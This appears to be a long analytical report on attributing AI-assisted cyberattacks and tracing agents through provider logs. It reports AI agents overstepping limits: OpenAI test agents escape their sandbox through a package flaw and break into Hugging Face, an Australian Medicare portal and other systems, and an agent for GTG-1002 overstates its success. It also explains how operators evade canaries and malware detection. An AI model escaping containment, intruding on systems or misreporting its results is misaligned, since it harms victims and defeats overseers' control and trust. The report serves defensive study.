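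Operators may give the model a false description of themselves. The contractor who monitored dissidents told Claude to play an analyst serving the Chinese government. People assign such roles to get a certain style of answer, so the instruction doesn't show that the contractor was a government analyst. In another case, someone designing a system to intercept torpedoes claimed to work for a US defence manufacturer. Anthropic concluded that this person was associated with a Chinese manufacturer but could not identify which one.

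Operators may also exaggerate their connections. The builders of a military drone swarm claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies. Anthropic could not verify this and judged that they were freelancers. Eight of the nine accounts it had linked to the group contained only ordinary freelance work, so an investigator who had read only the ninth might have believed the claim.

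Language needs similar care because models translate so well. One operator, who spoke no Arabic and worked in Chinese, used Claude to recruit informants in Syria by writing to them in the local Arabic dialect. The recipients had only the Arabic messages, while Anthropic also had the Chinese instructions. Investigators can usually learn more about the operator from the language of the instructions than from the language of the output, which is chosen to suit the audience. But an operator who expects investigators to read the log can translate the instructions too.

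Working hours can suggest an operator's time zone, but agents may keep working while their operators sleep, so investigators should look at when someone wrote a new instruction or approved a step, rather than at every request. Even a clear pattern fits several places, since Beijing, Taipei, Singapore and Perth share a time zone.

Target lists are mostly evidence about who sponsored an operation. In the Syrian case, the operator looked for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from Xinjiang in western China, who still had family there. Anthropic reasons that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage. But it had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The target list suggests who could use the information, but it doesn't show what arrangement the operator had with them.

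### GTG-10007: known people, unknown sponsor

Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, Hunan. This is the group whose logs contained thousands of calls to a decompiler. It targeted about fifty organisations, continuously searched for flaws in security products, and in one month found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment.

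Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates studying computing and communications at a university in Hunan. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic does not explain how it learned this, but people often ask chatbots to improve a CV or prepare them for an interview, which would put such details in the same logs as the attacks.

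| Evidence | Rung it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel projects with shared tools, servers and campaign notes | Account | How many people took part |
| Chinese speakers, probably living in Changsha | Person | Who they were |
| A degree course, an internship and job interviews | Person | Whether the university or either company knew about the attacks |
| Several operators working as a team | Organisation | Whether the team belonged to any institution |
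| Automated collection of foreign military and policy documents | State sponsor | Whether anyone had ordered it |

The personal details are unusually extensive, but they don't establish which organization, if any, was behind the activity. A former internship at Sangfor doesn't make the company responsible, and QiAnXin may have known nothing about a job applicant's activities. Anthropic says the collected documents matched the priorities of state intelligence, but it does not name a sponsor.

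Analysis of competing hypotheses is useful here because different pieces of evidence support different conclusions. The ratings below are illustrative, because Anthropic has published no such comparison.

| Evidence | A state agency directed the work | A contractor hoped to sell the results | The students worked for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen agents collected foreign documents, including US military ones, on a schedule | Expected | Expected | Somewhat surprising |
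| The group scouted foreign governments' networks | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| Operators attacked only Chinese victims by hand | Surprising | Somewhat surprising | Possible |
| One operator was looking for a hacking job | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| The group built a private stock of exploits | Expected | Expected | Expected |

The last row is the least useful for telling the explanations apart, although a stock of unpublished exploits may suggest a state. The third row is more useful. The group's automated workflows reached targets around the world, including a Southeast Asian government agency from which the group took citizens' records. But the operators concentrated their own efforts on victims inside China, which is an odd priority for a foreign intelligence service. They may have been practising, stealing for profit or testing companies for a Chinese client.

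No explanation fits every row well, and more than one could be true. Students could have done paid work for a contractor during the day and broken into companies for themselves at night. To choose between these explanations, investigators would need evidence such as a payment, a contract or a message assigning a target.

### GTG-20006: joining a group that others had named

Anthropic said less about the people involved in GTG-20006, but it could compare its evidence with other investigators' work. The group attacked government, defence and diplomatic targets, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole designs from a drone company and took over the messaging accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for APT29, which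 Western governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

| Evidence | Rung it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customised AI workflows that ran the operation from phishing to data theft | Account | Whether someone else had a copy |
| A Russian speaker using the alias "JackPoterz" | Person | The person's legal name and employer |
| An attack on hotel Wi-Fi that Microsoft described in July 2026 | Organisation | Whether another group copied the method |
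| Agreement with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard | Organisation | How much independent evidence each side had |
| A focus on Ukrainian officials and military drones | State sponsor | Whether the operators worked for the SVR or sold to it |

The hotel attack is the most distinctive evidence in the table. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi and redirected hotel guests to servers it controlled. It then combined hotel records with data from guests' devices to pick out people connected to Ukraine. If Anthropic saw the attack before Microsoft published its report, the group is unlikely to be an imitator. Anthropic gives no dates for the activity, so outsiders can't check which came first.

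Saying that evidence is "consistent with" a named actor is also a weaker claim than it may sound. A Russian-speaking operator is consistent with Midnight Blizzard and with every other Russian-speaking group. Such evidence is persuasive only if it would be hard to explain otherwise, and the hotel attack comes closest to that. Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft also doesn't count as two separate attributions if either company relied on the other's findings.

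GTG-20006 also shows why a provider's records may become more important to attribution. The group's agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt each detected program until it evaded them. Each rebuild can change a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, so defenders who use an old hash to recognise the malware may miss the new version. Anthropic could still recognise the workflow behind both versions, because the operators stored it in reusable instruction files and edited those files only to refine the process.

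### One model imitating five groups

When attackers let agents choose the techniques, the evidence on victims' systems may show less of the attackers' own style. Techniques were already an uncertain guide to who was behind an attack. Adamov and Carlsson trained eight standard classifiers on the techniques and other traces of ten Russian groups, then tested them on the evidence from WhisperGate. Five of the eight attributed the attack to Sandworm instead of Unit 29155, which US prosecutors had charged. Three of those five assigned Sandworm a probability of about 90 percent or more and Unit 29155 a probability of zero.

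Adamov and Carlsson also gave the evidence to ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o. It put Sandworm at 80 percent and four other groups at between 55 and 70 percent, for an impossible total of 330 percent. Unit 29155 was not among the five. They got a better answer after giving the model more intelligence to work with. Newer models are much more capable, but they would have the same difficulty telling apart two units of one service that used similar techniques.

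*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested whether an AI agent could pass for a known advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled group that pursues its targets over long periods, often for a state. The 20 experiments took place in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for training and testing. In each one, Claude Opus 4.6 played one of five state-linked groups while another agent defended the network. The defender started 30 minutes early, and each experiment lasted about six hours.

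The attackers compromised between 2 and 12 machines in each of the ten experiments on a simulated company network. They made almost no progress in the other ten experiments, which used a military network divided into well-separated parts. The researchers compared the attackers' techniques with each group's ATT&CK profile. Precision is the share of an agent's techniques that appear in the profile of the group it was imitating.

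| Group imitated | Country | Techniques observed | In the group's profile | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| APT29 | Russia | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 (Sandworm) | Russia | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with a capable model could imitate a state's hackers well enough to mislead investigators, and that this undermines attribution by technique. But they wrote each agent's instructions from the ATT&CK page of the group it was imitating, including the group's preferred techniques, and then scored the agent against the same profile. Their experiments therefore support the narrower claim that the agents could carry out some of the techniques they had been given.

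A run can also have high precision without resembling one group more than another. For example, the profiles of APT28, APT29 and APT41 all include stealing password hashes and using them to log in. The paper does not report how well the APT28 runs matched the APT29 profile, or how an agent with no group to imitate would have scored. Without those comparisons, the 71 percent could reflect either a good imitation of APT28 or an ordinary attack on a company network.

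The agents also used only 4 to 34 percent of the techniques in each profile that were possible in the simulated networks. They did not build custom malware, encrypt their communications with compromised machines or remove traces of their work, all of which investigators study closely. No investigators tried to identify the groups, so the experiments did not test whether the agents would have fooled anyone.

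The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, a company that sells AI security tools, and used its software to run the agents. One co-author works for the company that supplied the cyber ranges. The paper declares no competing interests, but both companies could benefit if people believe that AI attackers have made older defences inadequate. The findings come from a single attacking model, which also drafted the technique lists that a person then reviewed.

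The researchers also report that all 20 attacks began by scanning the network and guessing passwords, whichever group the agent was imitating. In eight of the ten company-network experiments, the agent also took over Velociraptor, a tool that defenders use to inspect and manage computers, though none of the groups' profiles had suggested this. If attackers from many countries use the same few models, their attacks may start to look alike even if none of them is imitating another.

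A good imitation could lead investigators to accuse the wrong state. If all attacks looked alike, investigators would have no good reason to accuse anyone, which is safer for an innocent country provided that they admit they don't know who was responsible.

Either problem affects the victim's evidence more than the provider's. In these experiments, a victim would have seen dozens of APT28's techniques, while the provider would have had the instruction to act as APT28, which the real APT28 would have little reason to give. The session might belong to a legitimate security team, since companies often practice defending against attacks by known groups. The provider's account records would also be the same whatever techniques the agent used.

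Attackers can weaken this advantage. They could list another group's techniques without naming the group, or plan the imitation on their own hardware. They could also plant foreign phrases and false personal details in their prompts. But a convincing false identity would have to match payment records, folder names and working hours over thousands of requests, and attackers don't know which of these the provider will compare. This makes the provider's evidence harder to fake, but investigators should still be suspicious of a single prompt that appears to reveal the attacker's identity.

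### Skill no longer points to a state

Investigators used to take a large and technically difficult operation as a sign of state support, because few others could afford the staff. In its September report, Anthropic writes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". The French-speaking activist who attacked 42 organisations worked alone, on a campaign that would once have needed a team.

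Anthropic doesn't apply this consistently. In the same report, it attributes "state-grade tradecraft" to a China-based user who researched microwave weapons, partly because the work, which the user produced with Claude, was so broad and sophisticated. Anthropic had better evidence, since the user claimed to edit an internal defence publication and wrote briefings for senior Chinese leaders. The quality of the briefings added little to this evidence, because a capable model can make almost anyone's work look professional.

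### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's most contested attribution is still that of GTG-1002, the group that used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations in 2025. Anthropic announced the case that November and said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Its full report described the attack in detail but gave no evidence for that judgement.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for the attribution in an interview with CyberScoop for *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared inactive during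 a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that Anthropic could not disclose.

These reasons support different levels of attribution. The holiday suggests where the operators lived, and the regular hours suggest that they had jobs, but both would fit either a ministry or a private contractor. The targets are some evidence about the sponsor, but many kinds of attacker target technology companies, banks and government agencies. The overlap in infrastructure could be the strongest evidence if only one group used those servers, but it would be much weaker if the overlap was in a commercial proxy service. Klein did not say which kind of infrastructure it was.

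Evidence about working time is also easy to count more than once, because people who keep office hours usually take weekends and holidays off too. Suppose 80 percent of salaried teams and 20 percent of other attackers keep office hours. Finding office hours in the logs then multiplies the odds of a salaried team by 4. If free weekends and free holidays each had the same ratio, treating all three patterns as independent would multiply the odds by 64, but the correct figure may be only slightly above 4.

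The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that others can search for in their own systems, and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without these indicators, other organisations could not find out whether the same group had attacked them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in.

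None of these three objections shows that Anthropic named the wrong country. Beaumont and Murray mainly wanted information that defenders could use, while Easterly wanted to know how much the AI had contributed. But the missing details would also have helped other companies test the attribution by comparing the group's servers with those of known Chinese groups.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, instead questioned why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own. Saade found this strange and suggested that they wanted to be caught to send Washington a message. Later cases make this less convincing. Anthropic's September report describes operators linked to Russia, China and Iran who used Claude while trying hard to hide, which suggests that they wanted a strong model. The same motive would explain why GTG-1002 used Claude.

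Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic does have commercial and political interests in how people see AI risk and its Chinese competitors. Those interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't make the attribution false.

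Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had agreements with it. Those organisations may have been able to check parts of the case, but the public can't tell what they received or whether they agreed with Anthropic about the sponsor.

Anthropic has since published indicators for several groups, including GTG-20006 and the dating-app studio, in its September 2026 report, so the complaint that the company never gives defenders anything to search for no longer holds. But the report lists no indicators for GTG-1002 or GTG-10007, so the original gap, for GTG-1002, remains.

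The September report also calls GTG-1002's attack a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". That sounds less certain than "high confidence". Anthropic has not explained the difference, but it uses "suspected" for state-sponsored groups in general and may not have changed its mind. In November, Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. By the September report's reasoning about sophistication, an operation of that size no longer suggests a state, which removes one possible argument for the original attribution.

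The public evidence makes a Chinese operator plausible but doesn't establish that the Chinese state directed the operation. The evidence that might establish state direction is not public.

### What outsiders can check

Published indicators let outsiders test some of a developer's claims. For the dating-app operation, Anthropic listed domains, a network address and the technical names of two apps. Researchers can look up who registered the domains, examine the apps and search for similar ones. But these details don't let them confirm that Claude wrote the messages or that the operators knew the service was deceptive, because that evidence is in the prompts.

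Higher levels of attribution are harder to test with indicators alone. A company that finds one of GTG-20006's addresses in its logs learns that it may be a victim, but not who rented the server or who gave the order.

Independent investigations can do more to confirm an attribution. In 2023, Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, described a surveillance product by the company S2T, using a brochure from leaked Colombian military files. When Anthropic later found someone building a similar system with Claude, it could compare that system with the journalists' description, and outsiders can compare the two accounts. In a case involving Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, researchers at INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that started its investigation and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Outside confirmation is most persuasive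 when neither side knew the other's conclusion beforehand, because an investigator who starts from a tip already has a suspect in mind.

Releasing the logs would let outsiders check more, but it could expose victims' passwords, stolen files and innocent users' conversations. Excerpts would be safer, but a provider could choose the ones that fit its conclusion. A better option would be to let a few independent investigators read the original records under a confidentiality agreement. They could then publish their own confidence level for each step of the attribution and the other explanations they considered.

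A provider could also publish a hash of its evidence file when it names someone. If it released the file years later, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the file had not changed, so the provider could not secretly revise its case with hindsight. The hash would not show that the original records were complete or that the provider had interpreted them correctly.

A court case or a leak sometimes shows later whether an attribution was right. The US charges over WhisperGate came more than two and a half years after the attack. Providers could keep a public list of their attributions, with the confidence they stated at the time, and note when later evidence confirms or contradicts each one. Readers could then see how often a provider's "high confidence" attributions had turned out to be right.

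## Joining the provider's logs with evidence held by others

A company that an agent has broken into can often work out which machines the agent entered and what it copied. But the company's records don't identify the account behind the agent and may not show which model it used, so the company may not know which provider to ask. The provider has the account and the conversation but little evidence of the damage, and it doesn't know which of its millions of sessions to read.

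### Two investigations of one intrusion

In July 2026, an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

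Hugging Face had an unusually full record of the attack. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the timeline within hours. It still didn't know which model the agents had used, or whether that model was hosted or ran on the attacker's own hardware. It reported the intrusion to the police.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were its own and were taking an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show what the models could do. The agents escaped the test environment through a flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages. They then looked for the test's answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

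Hugging Face could not have known from the traffic that no malicious operator was involved. The agents used exposed credentials, exploited flaws and moved between machines, as a criminal's agents would have done. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as seeing "no malicious intent", a statement made only after OpenAI had come forward.

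OpenAI took several days to make the connection. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in its research systems started a separate investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and it contacted Hugging Face so that the company could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

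The 14 Hugging Face user credentials alone would have been ambiguous evidence, because the agents had found them in a public dataset, where anyone else could have copied them. An unrelated attacker would have been much less likely to also use the same storage account and leave traces of OpenAI's server.

OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it also had evidence that a provider would normally lack. If a customer had run them, the server and its security alerts would have belonged to the customer. The provider might still have found the credentials and the storage account in the agents' prompts and tool results, but it would have needed a reason to look there.

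Hugging Face's analysis could have supplied that reason. The company first tried to study the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands, so it switched to an open model on its own hardware. A provider that received such requests could in principle search its logs for the same commands, but it would need a way for victims to submit evidence without triggering the safeguards meant for attackers.

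### How a canary leads to an account

The two companies found their match partly by luck. Chocron and colleagues propose creating one deliberately with a canary, a distinctive signal placed in content that the agent will read. Their protocol has four steps.

1. **Place the canary.** An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, acts for the victim. If the agent answers messages, the investigator can write to it. Otherwise, the investigator has to predict where the agent will go next, such as the next machine in a network it is scanning.
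2. **Record the time.** The investigator notes when the agent read the canary. A planted file, for example, can raise an alarm when someone opens it. If this happens at time τ, the search window runs from τ − δ to τ + δ, where the margin δ allows for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. **Search the logs.** The investigator sends the canary and the window to each participating provider, which searches the sessions that were active at that time.
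4. **Return the matches.** The provider ranks the matching sessions and looks up their accounts. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or give the result to the investigator for further inquiries.

Suppose an agent is exploring a hospital's network, and the investigator adds a file called "payroll-K7Q2M9.csv" to a folder the agent is about to list. The agent's software sends the list of files to the model, so the name reaches the provider's log. If the agent listed the folder at 02:14, the provider might search requests from 02:12 to 02:16 for that name, without showing the investigator the other sessions.

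Any sufficiently long piece of text that the agent read can serve as a canary if it was unique within the window, even if nobody planted it in advance. After an attack, a victim could supply an unusual file name or error message, as long as the victim knows roughly when the agent read it and the provider still has the log. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, so a victim who discovered a break-in after six weeks would probably be too late.

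If the investigator predicts the agent's path wrongly, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing. This lowers recall but doesn't implicate anyone else.

### Canaries that survive rewriting

An exact-text canary such as the payroll file works well if nobody interferes with it. In the experiments, the search recovered every reference code the researchers put into a conversation and every random identifier they put into a web server's response. The main difficulty is getting the text to the model, because an agent's software often strips or summarises a web page before the model sees it. When a filter removed anything that looked like tracking data, 90 percent of canaries in file names got through, compared with 24 percent of those in a page's hidden descriptive tags.

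A malicious operator can defeat exact-text canaries by having another program paraphrase everything before it reaches the provider. To handle this, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are patterns of meaning, style or structure rather than particular words. An investigator posing as a scammer's victim might sound angry, ask about a certain subject and keep returning to an earlier point. These features can survive a paraphrase, and a scam agent needs some of them to respond convincingly.

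Many real callers are angry, so a single feature like this cannot identify anyone. The investigator therefore lists n possible features, secretly picks k at random and works them into the content. The provider reports a session if it detects at least m of the k.

The secret choice makes evasion harder even if the operator has the whole list. Suppose the list has 30 features, the investigator picks 5, and the provider requires 3 of those 5 for a match. To escape, the operator must remove at least 3 of the 5 without knowing which they are. An operator who always removes the same 15 features will escape half the time, if the detector makes no mistakes. To be certain of escaping, the operator would have to remove 28 of the 30, probably along with much of what the agent needs to know.

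### Detection rates and false matches

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries on web pages, on conversations, and on sessions in which an agent solved hacking exercises. They planted five features in each. The provider had to find three in a conversation, or four in a web page or hacking session.

| Material | Found, no evasion | Found after general paraphrasing | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed features | False matches |
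|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking sessions | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Paraphrasing alone did little to reduce detection except in conversations. Rewriting aimed at the listed features was far more effective in conversations, because a short conversation shows each feature in fewer places than a web page does. Planting nine features made detection in conversations more robust. Aimed rewriting then reduced detection only to 84.7 percent, while doubling the length of the messages and removing more than a quarter of their names and numbers. In another test, with six features planted, aimed rewriting cut the share of hacking exercises that the agent solved from 39 to 17 percent.

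An operator who knew the whole protocol could instead discard any input that contained enough of the listed features. At strict settings, this filter discarded 43 percent of hacking sessions, 46 percent of web pages and 84 percent of ordinary conversations, so a scam agent using it would ignore most of the replies it received and make little money.

If 10,000 conversations are active during the search window, a false-match rate of 1.5 percent produces about 150 false matches along with the real one. Planting nine features and requiring six for a match lowers the rate to 0.2 percent, or about 20 false matches, but the provider then finds only 79 percent of marked conversations. Semantic matching therefore gives the provider a list of sessions to investigate rather than grounds for a ban. The investigator could shorten the list by planting a new set of features, though a conversation that naturally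 contains many of the listed features may well match twice.

The detection rates are also probably optimistic. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the detector had more text in which to find the features. The test data were also far less varied than a real provider's logs would be. A small language model wrote the conversations, and the false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions on 15 exercises.

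The computation a search needs depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not the size of the whole log. Chocron and colleagues timed only searches for exact text. In their tests, with up to 13,000 documents, search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the tokens that a provider already stores was about twice as fast as searching ordinary characters. Semantic canaries need more computation, because the provider has to run a classifier on every session in the window or apply a probe to saved activations.

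The protocol works only if the agent uses a hosted model and the provider keeps the text long enough to search it and does so honestly. The requester must also be authorised, or anyone could plant text on a website and ask who had read it. Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may belong to a reseller or someone whose key was stolen.

In the Hugging Face case, a search of customers' logs would have found nothing, because the agents were running inside OpenAI. OpenAI would also have had to search the records of its own tests.

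### Identifiers that websites can see

Another proposal is for agents to identify themselves to the websites they visit. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, has a bot attach a cryptographic signature to each request it sends to a website. The site checks the signature against a public key, so an impostor can't simply copy the bot's name. If the signature could also be traced to a provider or a registered operator, a victim could find it in its own logs and know immediately whom to contact, without anyone having to plant a canary or search through other customers' conversations.

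An attacker would leave the identifier out, and the provider can't add one to traffic that doesn't pass through its systems. A website could refuse unsigned requests, but this would also block people using ordinary browsers. Identifiers are therefore most useful for tracing well-meaning operators whose agents malfunction. They also let websites recognise an agent at every visit, whereas the canary protocol requires no advance registration and is used to find an account only after an incident.

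Without signatures, an agent's name is weak evidence of who runs it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The agents had used more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", and about 98.5 percent of the edits came from addresses in Microsoft's cloud. Anyone could have chosen those names, and many customers use that cloud. The evidence pointed to the right company, but OpenAI's acknowledgement that the agents were its own was much stronger evidence.

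### Sharing fragments between companies

A provider may also need evidence from its competitors. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. When an operator divides work like this, one provider's logs may contain the plan for a break-in but no sign that anyone carried it out, while the other's may contain a request to sort a large set of tax records without showing how the user got them.

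Providers now publish some of their findings. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks. Such reports help others recognise a method, but they can come months late, as some cases in Anthropic's September report did. By then, an operator could have moved to another provider.

Private channels, such as the one Anthropic used for its GTG-1002 indicators, can be faster. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Companies also contact each other directly, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

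What a provider shares determines what the recipient can do with it. A server address helps a possible victim search its network traffic, but another AI provider may never have received a connection from that server. The operator's instructions to the model, or the name of the targeted organisation, would be more useful to that provider because they are likely to appear in its own logs. These details are also more sensitive than a server address.

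Providers could limit the exposure by sharing a hash instead of the text. If two providers computed the same hash from a long instruction file, they would know that both had received that file without either sending it. But changing one character would change the hash, so an operator could avoid a match as easily as they could evade an exact-text canary.

The law also makes technical indicators easier to share than conversations. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was designed to protect companies that share such indicators, provided they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. But Congress gave the act an expiry date, and it lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025. AI companies lack the legal protection that US banks have when sharing suspicions about customers, so a provider that names a customer to a competitor may breach its contract or break privacy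 law.

### Telling the victim

The provider may be the first to know about a break-in. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

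OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to recognise the break-in and then at least another 29 to report it. The first delay is easier to excuse because OpenAI had to find the incident among an enormous number of records, whereas during the second it already knew which agency to contact. The prime minister said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

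Other cases moved at different speeds.

| Victim | When OpenAI's agents got in | When OpenAI recognised it | When OpenAI told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| New South Wales government | June | 29 September | After a 48-hour review |

The New South Wales dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. In that case, agents had accessed non-public historical bushfire data. OpenAI took about three months to discover the access, but reported it quickly once it knew. By then it was searching roughly 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

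TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the four further incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September, sets out rules for disclosing such behaviour to the public. Public disclosure serves a different purpose from notice to a victim. Researchers can learn from a report that doesn't name the victim, but the victim needs to know which of its systems to repair.

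All of these incidents involved OpenAI's own agents, so OpenAI could examine their full records without having to consider a customer's confidentiality. A provider would have less evidence if a customer's agent attacked someone. Agents can overstate their success, as Claude did when working for GTG-1002, so a provider that warned every organisation an agent claimed to have breached would send some false alarms. The organisations would then have to spend time checking them. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to check OpenAI's report, which was true.

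A useful notice would therefore separate what the provider has verified from what the agent reported. It should go to the victim's security team or, if nobody replies, to a fallback such as the national cybersecurity agency. It should also give exact times. The Medicare break-in happened between about four and five in the morning in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time, which many server logs use. A notice that gave only the date could have led its recipient to check the wrong day's records.

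The provider can send a warning before it knows who is responsible. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the exposed credentials, it had not yet established that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion. Hugging Face supplied the matching evidence in its reply.

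## Privacy: what monitoring exposes and how to limit it

A provider can search its logs for a victim's file names or stolen credentials only if it has kept its customers' text, and nearly all of that text comes from people who have done nothing wrong. How far monitoring intrudes on their privacy depends on what the provider stores, how long it stores it, and whether a person reads it.

### Four levels of intrusion

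The table ranks monitoring by how much of a user's work it exposes to other people.

| Level | What it can support | What it usually can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only (times, volumes, addresses, payments) | Linking accounts, noticing a stolen key | Whether the work was harmful |
| Automated scoring that no person reads | Recognising misuse in a session, blocking it in progress | Whether dual-use work had permission |
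| Summaries over many users | Finding new kinds of misuse and large coordinated campaigns | Who is responsible, or whether one unusual session was an attack |
| Staff reading a named user's sessions | Resolving flags, attribution, warning victims, hearing appeals | Anything that happened outside the logs |

Metadata is the least revealing level, but it can still show when someone works, where they connect from and who pays for their account. The ranking measures how much each level exposes, not how it affects the user. A user can lose an account because of an automated score even if nobody reads the conversation, while a summary of 500 conversations reveals little about any one of them.

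A provider can limit the intrusion by moving to a more revealing level of monitoring only when a less revealing one gives it reason to look closer. The false-positive rate then also measures lost privacy, because each false positive exposes a harmless conversation to closer inspection. At a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent, staff who read every flagged conversation would read 5,000 of the 10 million harmless conversations in the earlier example.

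### Why agent logs are more sensitive than chats

A chat log mostly contains what someone chose to type, but an agent's log also contains whatever its tools returned. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find an unpaid invoice. The agent searches the employee's mailbox and opens 40 emails, including one about a colleague's illness and another with a client's bank details. The provider receives the text of all 40, although the colleague and the client may never have used the service.

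A programming agent that repairs a website may read the company's source code and a settings file containing a database password. A request late in the session can include the session's history, so a reviewer who opens that one request may see nearly everything the agent has read.

When an operator uses an agent to steal data, the provider's logs can end up containing a copy of it. In the cases Anthropic reported in September, GTG-20006 took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority and emails from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic does not say how much of this material passed through Claude. An agent can copy a database with one command without sending its contents to the model, but it has to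 send at least some of them if the operator wants the model to sort them.

A provider has good reason to keep flagged sessions longest, since investigators may need them, but those sessions are also the most likely to contain victims' data. The victims did not agree to the provider's terms and usually can't ask it to delete their data because they don't know the provider has it. The same is true of people whose requests another company relayed to the model without telling them.

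### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in millions of conversations without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024).

1. **Extract features.** A small model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other private details. Ordinary software records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
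2. **Cluster.** Clio computes an embedding of each description, and an algorithm called k-means groups similar embeddings. It assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. **Apply minimum sizes.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Summarise.** A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
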